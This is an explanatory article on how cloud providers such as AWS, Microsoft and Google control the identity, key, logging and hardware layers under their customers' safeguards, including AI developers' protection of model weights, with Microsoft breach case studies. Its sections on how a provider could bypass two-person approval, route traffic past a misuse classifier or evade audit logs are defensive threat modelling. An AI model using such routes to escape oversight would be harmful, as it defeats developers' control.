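# Cloud Providers' Power over Their Customers' Safeguards

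## What does a cloud provider control beneath its customers' safeguards?

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over a network from a company that owns and runs the machines. A few very large providers, known as hyperscalers, sell most of it. The main ones are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Their customers include banks, hospitals, governments and many of the companies that develop advanced AI.

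A customer still has to protect what it keeps in a rented cloud. Its safeguards are measures that limit what people or AI models may do, such as access rules, encryption, logs, misuse filters and approval steps. In a cloud, the provider runs most of the systems that enforce these safeguards, which a company would run itself in its own server room. For example, an access rule is an entry in the provider's database, and the provider's software allows or blocks requests based on that entry. The provider, or a government that can give it orders, may therefore be able to get around a safeguard without attacking it in the usual sense.

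### The layers of a rented cloud

Engineers usually picture a cloud as a stack, in which each layer depends on the ones beneath it. From the building up, it looks roughly like this:

| Layer | What it does | Who administers it |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Houses, powers and guards the machines | The provider, sometimes alongside a data-center landlord |
| Hardware | Computes, stores data and carries network traffic | The provider |
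| Firmware | Starts the hardware and loads the next layer of software | The provider |
| Hypervisor | Divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and keeps them apart | The provider |
| Control plane | Creates machines, grants permissions, manages keys and records activity | The provider runs it; the customer sends it requests |
| Identity service | Checks who is asking and whether the rules allow it | The provider runs it; the customer writes its own rules |
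| Key service | Makes, stores and applies encryption keys | The provider runs it; the customer can set who may use its keys |
| Logs | Record who did what | The provider's software writes them; the customer reads its share |
| Customer software | Runs the customer's operating system, applications and AI models | The customer |

The identity, key and logging services are part of the control plane, but they have their own rows because most safeguards depend on one of them.

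Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the company operates everything from the virtualization layer down to the physical security of the site. The customer manages everything from the guest operating system up, which runs inside its rented virtual machine. AWS operates more of the system for more finished products. With Amazon S3, a file storage service, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, and the customer manages only its data, encryption options and permissions.

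Hyperscalers design much of the lower stack themselves. According to Google Cloud (2024), Google designs its own server boards and network equipment, and uses a security chip, Titan, to recognize its genuine machines. As a server starts, Google's systems check that it loads the intended software, and only machines that pass can get the credentials they need to communicate with the rest of the network. Google can also revoke a machine's identity centrally. AWS's *Confidential computing* describes a comparable design, Nitro, made up of dedicated cards for network and storage traffic, a security chip and a slimmed-down hypervisor. These designs protect well against outsiders who tamper with a server, but the provider decides which software is the intended software at these layers.

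The term "control plane" comes from network routers. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that a router's data plane moves packets according to rules, and its control plane creates and distributes those rules. In a cloud, the data plane does the daily work of running machines and reading files, and the control plane creates, changes and deletes things. When a customer makes a single request to launch a virtual machine, the provider's control plane software finds a physical host with room for it, connects it to the network, prepares a disk, generates credentials and applies the firewall rules.

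The identity service has the widest reach of these components. On AWS, the Identity and Access Management service (IAM) must authenticate and authorize every operation. A single IAM control plane in Northern Virginia holds the rules for all of AWS's commercial regions and sends copies to each region, where local systems apply them. A request to Google Cloud similarly goes to a central identity service and then through checks on permissions, quotas, billing and network boundaries before it reaches the service that does the work.

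Google's storage systems encrypt customer data by default, with keys that Google owns and manages. A customer that wants its own keys can create them in Cloud KMS, which is also a Google service.

### The root of authority

Permissions in a computer system form a chain. An employee can open a file because an administrator assigned them a role, and the administrator can assign roles because the account's owner allowed it. The party at the end of the chain, whose control every other permission depends on, is the system's root of authority.

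A customer's most powerful administrator role is not the highest authority over its cloud account, because the provider can restore that role to whomever its staff accept as the owner. Every AWS account begins with a "root user" that has complete access to everything in the account, and Microsoft's nearest equivalent is the Global Admin. According to guidance on Microsoft's support site, a company that has lost all its Global Admins should open a support ticket, and Microsoft's Data Protection team can then verify the company's identity and regain access to the administrator accounts. Eckstrom (2026), in *Recover Global Admin Microsoft account with lost MFA Access lockout*, asked for this help on Microsoft's forum, and sixteen days later a moderator replied that the team had resolved the sign-in problem. At AWS, the last resort for a root user who has lost a second-factor device is a form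 that goes to AWS Support. Few customers would want providers to give up this power, since the alternative is permanent loss of the account.

Customers' security plans often leave out the cloud provider's control over the systems beneath their safeguards. Such a plan normally starts from a threat model, a list of who might attack and how. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), one of the more detailed public examples, explains how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would guard its model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The plan covered hacktivists, criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic insiders", meaning insiders without access to the systems that process the weights. It excluded state attackers that target Anthropic specifically, and insiders who have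 access to those systems or can request it. Anthropic had widened the insider exclusion that same month, and it has revised the policy since.

The 2025 document describes cloud providers as companies that an attacker might break into and as some of the outside partners that must run controls equivalent to Anthropic's own. Its list of attackers does not include a provider that acts on its own initiative or on a government's orders. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, pressed Anthropic on this point, asking whether Google, Microsoft or Amazon could extract the weights if their executives backed the attempt.

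Contracts and compliance reports generally stand in for any direct check on the provider. AWS's customers "inherit" its physical controls, and they evaluate its side of the arrangement using documents that AWS supplies. The UK government's guidance *Implementing the Cloud Security Principles* (2014) is frank about what such evidence is worth:

- If a provider merely asserts that it meets a standard, customers rely on its honesty, accuracy and completeness.
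- A contract helps if its requirements are specific and measurable. Generic clauses may be unenforceable.
- A certificate may cover the wrong scope, and to award one an auditor need only verify that a control, or a policy about it, exists. Whether the control works is a separate matter.
- Independent testing gives better grounds for confidence, but only about the service as it stood on the day of the test.

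The guidance is old and the certification schemes have changed, but these limits seem to come from the kind of evidence rather than from any one scheme. The twelfth UK principle covers the systems that a provider's own administrators use. AWS's *Principle 12* repeats the warning that an attacker who compromises those systems could gain "the means to bypass security controls". It adds, accurately, that satisfying the principle requires "no action on the part of the customer", though there is also little that a customer could do.

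This trust is probably sensible for most customers. A major cloud provider has a large security staff and would lose a lot of business if it abused its position. AI developers have more reason to worry, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google build their own AI models and governments are increasingly interested in what the strongest models can do.

### Reading, changing and stopping

A cloud provider's control may include the abilities to read what a customer keeps in the cloud, change it, or stop it from working. A customer would want to defend against each of them in a different way.

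A cloud provider's control can include reading a customer's model weights, user conversations, keys or logs. Google Cloud staff have no access to customer data by default (Google Cloud, 2025). An employee who needs access must give a valid justification and get a colleague's approval. Customers can buy an option that requires their own approval as well, but during an outage engineers can access the data without it, though the tools log what they do.

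Changing means altering data, permissions or running software. Google describes its internal controls as limits on the ability of staff to "view or modify" customer data, so it evidently believes modification needs limiting. In Google's own example, automated detectors flag possible bitcoin mining on a customer's virtual machine, and Google investigates, confirms that malware is present and removes it. Most customers would be grateful, but the provider is still altering what runs inside a customer's machine on its own initiative.

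Stopping can mean suspending an account, refusing a request, disabling a key or shutting down a machine. It requires no secrets or access to data. It can also disrupt safeguards while the rest of a system keeps running. AWS warns that if a network fault cuts a region off from the central IAM service, existing credentials will mostly keep working, but customers might be unable to add, modify or remove permissions. A company could then discover that a thief had taken over an employee's account and be unable to revoke its permissions. A provider could cause the same problem by deliberately blocking changes.

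A defense against one of these powers may not protect against another. AWS says Nitro gives its operators no way to log in to the underlying servers or read the memory of customers' virtual machines, and that the maintenance commands they do have cannot reach customer data. If that is right, Nitro blocks the most direct way to get a model's weights while they are in use. But the evidence is AWS's account of its own design, and it covers only what operators can do with the system as built. AWS builds the system and could change it, and it can still switch the machines off.

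Google offers specialized hardware that can "help enforce isolation against Google's administrative privileges", according to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*. The hardware can also supply attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software it has loaded. Google's administrative privileges are probably considerable, since customers would otherwise have little use for isolation from them.

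### Five safeguards and what lies under them

An AI developer might rent all its computing from one hyperscaler and protect its best model with encrypted weights, role-based access, two-person approval, a misuse classifier and an audit log. This example is simplified, but Anthropic reported versions of all five safeguards in 2025. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, OpenAI's 2024 account of its research systems described a design built on Microsoft Azure that used Microsoft's Entra ID to manage identity and stored credentials and other secrets in key management services.

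1. The encrypted weights rely on the key service. When the model starts up, the developer's server asks that service to unlock the file, and the identity service confirms that the server has permission. The weights then sit decrypted in the memory of the provider's hardware. Encryption of this kind defeats a thief who walks off with a disk. It does much less against someone who controls the key service, unless the developer has taken extra steps to keep the keys elsewhere.

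2. Role-based access gives each employee only the permissions that the job requires. The roles are entries in the identity service, so anyone able to write to that service can create a new role or hand out an old one.

3. Two-person approval is partly the developer's own work. In Anthropic's version, an employee who wants access to weights must present a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's consent, and the permission expires automatically. In this example, the approval tool is a program on a rented machine, and all it can do at the end is instruct the identity service to open access for a while. A permission written directly into the identity service never passes through the tool, and no second person hears of it.

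4. The misuse classifier is a program, often itself a language model, that reads what users ask and what the model answers, and blocks dangerous exchanges. It relies on the control plane, which starts the machines it runs on and sets the network routes that bring traffic to it. Someone who controls that layer could start a different version or route requests past it. And a copy of the weights running somewhere else has no classifier at all.

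5. The audit log relies on the provider's logging service, which records the requests that arrive through the provider's normal interface. If the provider's staff do something underneath that interface, the developer sees an entry only if the provider's software generates one and passes it on. Google does this for many services through a product called Access Transparency. It also keeps internal logs of irregularities in its own software deployments, which its own security team monitors.

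A thief with one employee's stolen password faces five separate obstacles: the roles, the two-person approval, the encryption, the classifier and the log. Someone who controls the identity service can bypass the roles and the two-person approval together, and largely defeat the encryption as well. Someone who controls the whole control plane can also defeat the classifier and the log. No single engineer at a hyperscaler is likely to have that much access. Google, for instance, can require a second authorized engineer to approve sensitive operations, and it runs some key management services on dedicated machines. But the company's leadership, or a court with power over the company, has authority over all of these internal divisions.

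### The arithmetic of a shared root

Reliability engineers use the term common-mode failure for one fault, or one actor, that defeats several safeguards that their designers had counted as independent. A short formula gives a sense of how much it matters. Suppose that a system has *n* safeguards and that disaster follows only if all of them fail. Let *p* be the probability that any one safeguard fails by itself, and let *c* be the probability that the root they share fails and takes all of them with it. The probability of disaster is then

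P = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

The first term covers the case where the root fails. The second covers the case where the root holds (probability 1 − c) but every safeguard fails, each for a separate reason.

If five safeguards each fail with probability 0.1, are independent and share no root, *c* is zero and P is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, so they all fail together once in 100,000. Adding a shared root that fails with probability 0.01 raises P to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001, which is 0.0100099, or about once in 100. Total failure is then about a thousand times more likely than the designers would expect from counting the layers. These numbers are illustrative and do not estimate the reliability of any real provider.

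Once a shared root accounts for most of P, adding safeguards on top of it lowers P very little. A sixth layer would bring P down from 0.0100099 to about 0.0100010, while halving *c* would cut P almost in half.

The hard part in practice is estimating *c*. Engineers can measure how often disks fail at random, but copying a customer's weights is a decision made by the provider or by a government that orders it. Estimating *c* therefore means judging motives, law and internal controls, and its value could jump in a political crisis. It also differs between the provider's powers, since the chance that a provider suspends a customer's account may be very different from the chance that it secretly alters a classifier.

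The formula alone is not a reason to leave the cloud, either. *p* may be as low as 0.1 only because of the hyperscaler's engineering. Suppose the developer moved everything into its own building and, generously, that this removed the shared root altogether. If it then ran each safeguard less well, so that *p* rose to 0.4, all five would fail together with probability 0.4⁵, or 0.01024, slightly worse than before the move.

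## How can a provider's staff reach a customer's systems?

Part of *c*, the chance that a shared root fails, comes from the provider's employees. An employee might abuse their access to a customer's systems, or an attacker might take over the employee's account. Most cloud services need some staff access because somebody has to repair them and answer customers' questions. Providers can limit who has access, how long it lasts and how much it covers.

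### The routes in

Google Cloud gives four reasons its staff may access customer data: a customer's request for support, an outage or failed tool, a legal request from a third party, and a review that Google starts. Staff can also affect customers by changing the provider's software or handling its machines, and contractors do some of this work.

A provider's staff usually access a customer's systems to resolve support tickets. Google's support staff get only low-sensitivity data, such as the name of a storage folder that the customer can no longer open. Harder problems go to people with wider permissions. Google Cloud (2020) described escalation from front-line representatives to technical support engineers, and then to the engineers who build and run the service.

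Emergency repair probably gives staff the widest access. During an outage, Google's engineers use tools that give them direct access to customer data, to back it up or recover it quickly. They can do this without the customer's approval, but only if they are on the list of people allowed to access that resource. For many services, the customer can see log entries during the outage.

Google conducts its own reviews to look for security problems, fraud and abuse, or to check compliance. It says these reviews are rare, but it decides when one is necessary. Legal requests are also rare, according to Google, and only its legal team can generate a valid justification for them.

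An engineer who cannot open a customer's files might still reach them by changing a program that handles them. Google therefore checks that someone has reviewed and approved new software before it runs on production machines. This makes it harder for one employee, or someone who has stolen that employee's account, to reach data through code. Customers can see little of this process. In 2020 Google said that they could not see its logs of exceptions to the deployment rules. It also described its Access Transparency logs, which customers can see, as a record of manual, targeted access, so a program that read the same data automatically would presumably not appear in them.

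The people who can reach a customer's systems may also include subcontractors' staff, whom the customer did not hire and the provider does not directly employ. Google publishes a list of its subcontractors, which include support vendors, and assesses their security.

Technicians can also physically reach the machines. Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but tampering with a running server is a more serious threat, and researchers have used it to attack even specially protected hardware.

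### Temporary permissions and second approvals

To reach customer data, a Google employee must:

- belong to the relevant access list
- regularly read and acknowledge Google's data access policies
- use a trusted device
- sign in with a physical security key
- give a justification, such as a ticket number, which the access tool evaluates along with the employee's role and the context
- get another qualified employee's approval, if the tool requires it
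- get the customer's approval, if the customer has enrolled in Access Approval, Google's counterpart to Microsoft's Customer Lockbox.

Google is not quite consistent about the colleague's approval. Its statement of principles requires approval for any access to customer data, but its list of conditions requires it only if the tool requires it. An outsider cannot easily tell which kinds of access an employee can still get alone.

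Google also makes the access temporary, a practice that engineers call just-in-time elevation. Traditionally, an administrator held powerful permissions all the time, and anyone who stole the account got all of them. Under this practice, the employee normally holds none. They request a particular permission and give a reason, and the system checks the request before issuing a credential that works on certain resources for a limited time. A stolen account therefore gives a thief less access, and every use leaves a record of the request that someone can examine later. But the time limit does not control what the employee does while the permission lasts.

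Two-person approval helps protect a customer's data from a dishonest employee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one employee in 1,000 would copy the data for a bribe, and that a randomly chosen colleague has to approve each request. The chance that both are corrupt is about one in a million. This protection depends on the two employees deciding independently, so it doesn't work if a senior manager orders both of them to cooperate.

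The company's management also decides who may approve requests, sets the policy that the tools enforce, and can have engineers change the tools. Management would still need several people to cooperate, and some of them might refuse or tell the press. So two-person approval gives some protection even against management, but this depends on employees being willing to object.

### How AWS's Nitro keeps operators out

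AWS has tried to remove all staff access to the servers that run its customers' virtual machines. Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system. AWS says its Nitro System gives its operators no such access.

Nitro's cards take over much of the provider's work from the server's main processor. They run AWS firmware on chips that AWS designed, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. One component, the Nitro Controller, is the only management connection between the server and the control plane. It waits for commands, checks cryptographically that each comes from a caller with the right permission, and logs each command.

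The hypervisor waits for instructions from the controller in the same way. It has no networking software, so it cannot open a connection to the outside. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that AWS would treat any attempt by the hypervisor to start communicating as a sign of a firmware flaw or a break-in, and an alarm would alert its operators.

AWS says that, because of this design, its operators cannot debug some rare faults on the machine where they occur. They have to work with the customer, at the customer's request, to reproduce the fault on separate test hardware.

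Google's and AWS's descriptions are hard to compare directly because they differ in scope. Google's covers staff access to customer data across its cloud services. AWS's claim about Nitro covers the servers of EC2, its virtual machine service, the storage inside those servers, and encrypted EBS volumes (disks that a virtual machine reaches over the network).

### What NCC Group reviewed

In late 2022 AWS commissioned NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, assessed seven claims:

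1. No AWS employee can log in to the underlying server.
2. No administrative command can access customer content on it.
3. No employee can access customer content on the server's own storage or on encrypted EBS volumes.
4. No employee can access encrypted data as it crosses the network.
5. Administrative commands always require authentication and authorization.
6. AWS always logs their use.
7. Servers run only tested and signed software from an authorized deployment service, and no employee can install code directly.

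Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supported all seven and that it had no emergency procedure for bypassing the protections. Operators' credentials expire quickly and work only on particular resources, and quotas limit how many machines one operator can affect in a given period. They compared a malicious operator's potential damage to that of a small hardware failure. An operator could therefore still interrupt some customers' machines, even without a way to read them.

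The reviewers interviewed AWS engineers and read AWS's documents. They tested nothing, did not examine the implementation in depth, and could not vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them. They did not assess the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards, EC2's control services or physical security. AWS has since presented this limited review as confirming all of Nitro's security claims.

They also gave no assurance about later technical changes or departures from policy, whether chosen or compelled ("choisis ou contraints"). This is probably the most important limit for a customer worried about governments. The review is good evidence that AWS designed Nitro to keep its operators out, but much weaker evidence about what AWS could do if it changed the design.

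### What the 2026 proof covers

AWS now has much stronger evidence about part of the hypervisor. In 2026 it released the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that keeps virtual machines apart, on servers with its Graviton5 processor. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the full Nitro Hypervisor does too many jobs for anyone to easily prove it correct, so AWS moved the critical isolation code into a separate program beneath it. The hypervisor still controls which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it must rely on the engine to perform any operation that touches a customer's data, and the engine checks each request.

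AWS's engineers then used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification in every possible state, not just in the tested cases. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report roughly 330,000 lines of machine-checked models and proofs. They proved that the engine behaves as specified, is free of memory errors and crashes, and has two properties that bear directly on customers' data.

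The first, integrity, means that operations on one virtual machine cannot change the private state of another. The second, confidentiality, takes a little more explaining. Write *s* ~ *t* if an observer cannot tell two possible states of the system apart. The proof shows, roughly, that

if *s* ~ *t*, then step(*s*) ~ step(*t*)

If the observer cannot distinguish the two states before an operation, they still cannot do so afterward. Suppose that two machines have the same public number but different private ones. If a program changed the public number depending on the private one, the observer could tell the machines apart and would learn something secret. The proof rules out such leaks, except for specific information that the engine is supposed to release.

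This is far better evidence than a design review, since it concerns the program itself. It rules out a large class of bugs that a malicious neighbor on the same server, or an attacker who had taken over the hypervisor, might otherwise exploit. But it has limits:

- The proof covers the core operations for creating, running and shutting down virtual machines, and several others. It does not yet cover the management of devices attached through PCI, the standard connection for add-on hardware.
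- Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, notes that it assumes that the hardware and the compiler, which turns the source code into a program, work correctly.
- Graviton5 is a general-purpose processor. Large AI models mostly run on specialized chips, so the proof probably does not reach most of the servers where an AI developer would load its weights.

### What stays with AWS

Nitro restricts AWS's employees much more than it restricts AWS as a company. AWS writes the firmware, and it says the Nitro Controller manages the firmware that the rest of the server loads. The servers accept only signed software, but AWS controls the signing. Redford and Kuan judged that no malicious operator or developer could get an unauthorized function through this process. That judgment does not cover a function that AWS's management has authorized.

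Similarly, the proof applies only to the version of the isolation engine that AWS's engineers analyzed. AWS says it will maintain the proofs as it adds features, and it plans to let third parties inspect them along with the source code. That would help outsiders judge the published program, but a customer cannot determine from a proof alone which program its server is running.

AWS also keeps control of managed services, such as file storage and key management, whose software handles data outside the customer's virtual machine. Nitro may protect the servers that software runs on, but NCC Group's seven claims do not cover what the software can do, or what the team that runs it can make it do.

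AWS (2026) says it has also written its limits on operator access into its service terms. This gives customers a legal claim if AWS chooses to break those limits, but the terms would probably help less if a law required AWS to do so.

### Digital escorts at the US Defense Department

Three failures at Microsoft show how the provider's authority can end up with someone who should not have it. The first involved engineers Microsoft itself employed.

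The US Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, but Microsoft relies on engineers around the world, including in China. In 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had got around this problem for nearly a decade with "digital escorts", US-based workers with security clearances. A foreign engineer described a job, such as updating a firewall or fixing a bug, and the escort copied the engineer's commands into the department's cloud.

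The commands ran on systems that held some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations. Microsoft said that its foreign engineers had no direct access. But the escorts often knew much less about the systems than the engineers they supervised. One escort said "we really can't tell" whether the engineers' work is malicious. ProPublica described an opportunity for spies but did not identify a case in which spies had used it.

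The department's rules on citizenship and clearance offered little protection here, because the escort who entered the commands met them. Technical access rules would have had the same weakness, since the commands came from an authorized person. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the system, said audit logs and other safeguards kept the risk minimal. Logs could help investigators afterward, but they would not have helped an escort recognize a harmful command before running it.

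Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts, but several former officials had never heard of them, including John Sherman, who had been the department's chief information officer. The security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department, which ProPublica later obtained, did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China. Like most cloud customers, the department had been relying on its provider's documents, and it would have wanted to know what they left out.

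In July 2025, soon after the first report, Microsoft said it had stopped using China-based engineers to support the department's systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an audit and an investigation, and in September the department banned its technology vendors from using personnel in China for this work. These changes dealt with the engineers' location, but an escort who cannot judge an engineer's commands would be a weak safeguard wherever the engineer worked.

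ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used a similar arrangement in a separate cloud for other federal agencies, including parts of the Justice Department, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Education. AWS and Google Cloud declined to comment on the record about whether they use escorts.

### The stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558. The most detailed public account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts.

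When someone signs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a temporary pass signed with a secret key. The email service accepts the token if the signature is valid. Storm-0558 had obtained one of these keys and could make its own tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts only, but because of a software flaw, the email service also accepted tokens signed with it for business and government accounts. Storm-0558 could therefore open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

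Passwords and second-factor checks did not stop the hackers, because users go through those checks to get a token, and the hackers forged their tokens instead. A customer's rules about who could open which mailbox did not stop them either, because a forged token could identify the hacker as the mailbox's owner.

One customer safeguard did work. The State Department had paid for a premium license that logged access to individual emails, and its security team had written an alert for unusual activity. That alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", revealed the break-in, which Microsoft had missed. Few if any of the other victims had bought the same logs. Microsoft could not later give those victims logs from the period of the attack, because it had never collected them.

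The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. That year it stopped replacing its consumer keys after the manual replacement process contributed to a major outage. No automatic alert warned its staff that old keys were still active.

Nobody has established how the hackers got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realized that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. Its leading theory still involved an engineer's account that Storm-0558 had taken over in 2021. The engineer had joined Microsoft through an acquisition, and the hackers had already compromised the engineer's device when Microsoft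 connected it to the corporate network. If this theory is right, the hackers reached the key through an employee's ordinary access. Microsoft considered a malicious insider unlikely.

Microsoft invalidated the stolen key, fixed the flaw and replaced its other signing keys within weeks. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), the company has since moved its signing keys into dedicated security hardware and replaces them automatically. By late 2025 it had also moved about 95% of the machines that sign tokens for Entra ID, its identity service for organizations, to confidential computing, which isolates a program's memory from the machine's operator.

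The Cyber Safety Review Board also recommended separate keys for different customers, so that one stolen key would expose fewer customers. It wanted providers to give customers free logs of all access to their data, including access by the provider. Other providers already had some of the protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, kept a record of many of the credentials it issued, which made forged ones easier to recognize.

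These measures make a signing key harder to steal and less useful to a thief. But Microsoft still runs the system that signs the tokens, so it could presumably issue a valid token for a customer's account without stealing a key.

### The actor-token flaw

Two years later, the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found an even more far-reaching flaw in Entra ID. Microsoft's services used undocumented "actor tokens" to act on behalf of users. An old interface did not validate these tokens properly, so a token from one organization's account could work in another's.

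Mollema writes in *One Token to rule them all* that an attacker could have used a flaw in Entra ID to do anything an organization's Global Admin can do. This included creating new identities, giving them any permission, and using them to reach the organization's Microsoft 365 and Azure systems. The flaw affected nearly every organization that used Entra ID.

Many organizations write "conditional access" policies, which can require, for instance, that administrators sign in from an approved device. The Stack reported that these policies did not apply to actor tokens. The victim's logs would also have been of little help. Techzine's *Dutch hacker* explains that Microsoft did not log requests for actor tokens, and that any such log would have appeared in the attacker's account. The old interface also kept no log of the calls made to it. Nobody appears to have exploited the flaw, but customers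 could do little to check this.

Mollema reported the problem on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft fixed it three days later, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Microsoft Entra ID Vulnerability*. Microsoft later blocked applications from requesting actor tokens for the old interface. Customers did not have to install anything, because the flaw was in a service that only Microsoft runs. Few could have known they had been exposed until September 4, when Microsoft published a brief security notice.

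## What do Customer Lockbox and similar approval features stop?

Microsoft's Customer Lockbox and Google's Access Approval let customers approve or refuse requests by the provider's employees to access their data. Google's Access Transparency gives customers a record of what employees did. These features work well for ordinary support, but they offer much less protection against access in emergencies, under court orders or by decision of the provider's own management.

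### How a Customer Lockbox request works

Microsoft offers one version of Customer Lockbox for Azure and another for Microsoft 365, its email and office software. The Azure version is free to customers with an Azure support plan, and a Global Admin has to turn it on.

Suppose that an AI developer's virtual machine on Azure keeps failing and its own engineers cannot fix it. According to Microsoft, the process then goes as follows:

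1. The developer opens a support ticket, and Microsoft assigns it to a support engineer.
2. The engineer tries to solve the problem with standard tools and the data that Azure generates about its own operation.
3. If that fails, the engineer or a colleague asks Microsoft's just-in-time system for temporary extra permissions. The system considers which resources the request covers, how the engineer signed in and what level of permission they want. It may also require approval from someone at Microsoft, such as a support lead.
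4. If the work requires direct access to customer data, the system creates a Lockbox request. Microsoft has given the example of a remote desktop session on a customer's virtual machine.
5. Microsoft emails the customer's approvers. For particular resources, these are the owners of the Azure subscription that contains them, or people with a special approver role. For the organization's whole Entra ID directory, they are its Global Admins.
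6. An approver signs in to Azure, reads the request and the support ticket, and approves or denies it. Approval gives the engineer access for the period stated in the request. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access.
7. Azure records the request and its outcome in logs that the customer can read.

Microsoft can also start a request without a ticket, if it finds the problem itself.

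The Microsoft 365 version is stricter in some ways. Microsoft says one of its support managers must approve each request before the customer sees it. The request expires after 12 hours, and access lasts at most four hours. The customer's audit log lists the engineer's actions under the name "Microsoft Operator". The log entries Microsoft describes for Azure cover the request itself, so an Azure customer may learn less about what the engineer did.

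In 2025, Lockbox covered about 40 Azure services, including virtual machines, storage and Azure's service for using OpenAI's models. An AI developer could therefore use Lockbox to protect weights stored on Azure or loaded onto a virtual machine. Lockbox did not cover Key Vault, Azure's key service, though Microsoft may have other ways of keeping its staff out of it.

### When Microsoft does not ask

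Microsoft says that three kinds of access do not trigger a Lockbox request:

- **Emergencies.** Microsoft may need to act urgently to restore a service, prevent the loss of data, or investigate a security or abuse incident. It says that these events are rare and usually do not require access to customer data.
- **Inadvertent exposure.** An engineer who is repairing the platform may see customer data by accident. For example, someone who records network traffic to diagnose a fault may capture some of a customer's data with it.
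- **External legal demands.** Microsoft does not use Lockbox to ask a customer's permission before it answers a warrant or subpoena. It says that it tries to redirect whoever sent a subpoena to the customer.

Microsoft has broadened its description of the emergency exclusion. In July 2024, the description covered restoring services and preventing data loss, but did not mention investigations. By mid-2025, Microsoft had added security and abuse incidents. This may have just clarified existing practice, but it matters to customers because they can usually tell when there is a major outage, whereas they may not know that Microsoft is investigating them for abuse.

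Azure's OpenAI service has a separate process for reviewing possible misuse. Automated systems flag suspicious prompts and answers, which authorized Microsoft employees may then read. Microsoft says these employees need just-in-time approval from their team managers. The customer apparently has no say in individual reviews, even though Lockbox covers the service. A company that tests models for dangerous capabilities might trigger these flags unusually often. Some customers can avoid human review by getting Microsoft's approval for modified monitoring, but only "managed customers", generally those with a Microsoft account team, can apply.

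### How Google asks first and reports afterward

Google turns on Access Transparency by default for every organization that uses Google Cloud. Customers have to turn on Access Approval themselves and can choose which services it covers.

When a Google employee needs a customer's data, Access Approval sends a request that lists the resource, the reason, the countries where the employee works and is currently located, and when the access would end. According to Google Cloud's *Approving Access Approval requests*, the approver can be a person, a group or a program to which the customer has given the approver role. The employee has no access while the request is pending, and the system dismisses the request if nobody approves it within 14 days or before it expires. The customer can also revoke an approval, and access ends if Google closes the support case behind it.

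Until an approval expires, any Google employee with the same justification and a matching location can use it. It also covers everything inside the approved resource, so approving access to a storage folder gives access to all the files in it.

Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* says that in an urgent outage the system may approve an access request automatically and record it as "auto-approved". Google Cloud's *Anatomy of an Access Approval request* says that Google uses the same label for some access in response to legal requests. Such access previously left no trace in Access Approval. Google disables automatic approval in EU Data Boundary with Access Justifications and Sovereign Controls by Partners, two products for customers with stricter requirements about who controls their data. The outage exception is therefore partly a choice about how quickly Google should be able to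 make repairs.

Google Cloud's *Access Approval documentation* describes these controls as designed to keep staff from accessing customer data "without your explicit consent". This overstates the standard product's protection, because the product allows automatic approval, which is not consent.

Access Transparency records access whether or not the customer approved it in advance. Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* lists what each entry can contain, including the resource, the action, the time, the reason, and the employee's job family and location. An entry that shows permission to read customer data does not confirm that the employee read any. Some entries now record access by AI support agents, and these give no location.

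Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* gives five situations in which Google writes no entry:

- The law forbids Google from telling the customer.
- The customer gave the employee access through its own permission settings. Its ordinary audit logs, if enabled, record what the employee does.
- The access does not target a particular customer's data. For example, an engineer might look up the average size of records in a database that many customers share.
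- The employee sees only a public identifier or a name, such as that of a storage folder.
- Google's standard automated systems access the data.

These exclusions also apply to Access Approval. The last one doesn't cover a person who uses an automated system to reach content. Google Cloud's *Overview of administrative access controls* classes this as human access, which Access Transparency should log.

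Access Approval supports more than 100 Google services, including the identity and key services and Google's specialized AI chips, called TPUs. It also covers Vertex AI, a platform for building and running AI models. But Google Cloud says it does not log all staff access when a customer uses Vertex AI to serve its own trained model from a "custom container", a software package that the customer built. In August 2026 Google Cloud also warned that it did not always log staff access to data in its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

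### Six cases

The table shows what a customer would learn from each feature if it covers the service in question. "Never told" means that the feature would not notify the customer, though the provider might do so some other way.

| Case | Customer Lockbox for Azure | Google's Access Approval | Google's Access Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine support that needs customer data | Asked | Asked | Told later |
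| Urgent repair during an outage | Never told | Told later | Told later |
| Abuse review | Never told, if Microsoft treats it as an emergency | Asked, or told later if Google treats it as an emergency | Told later |
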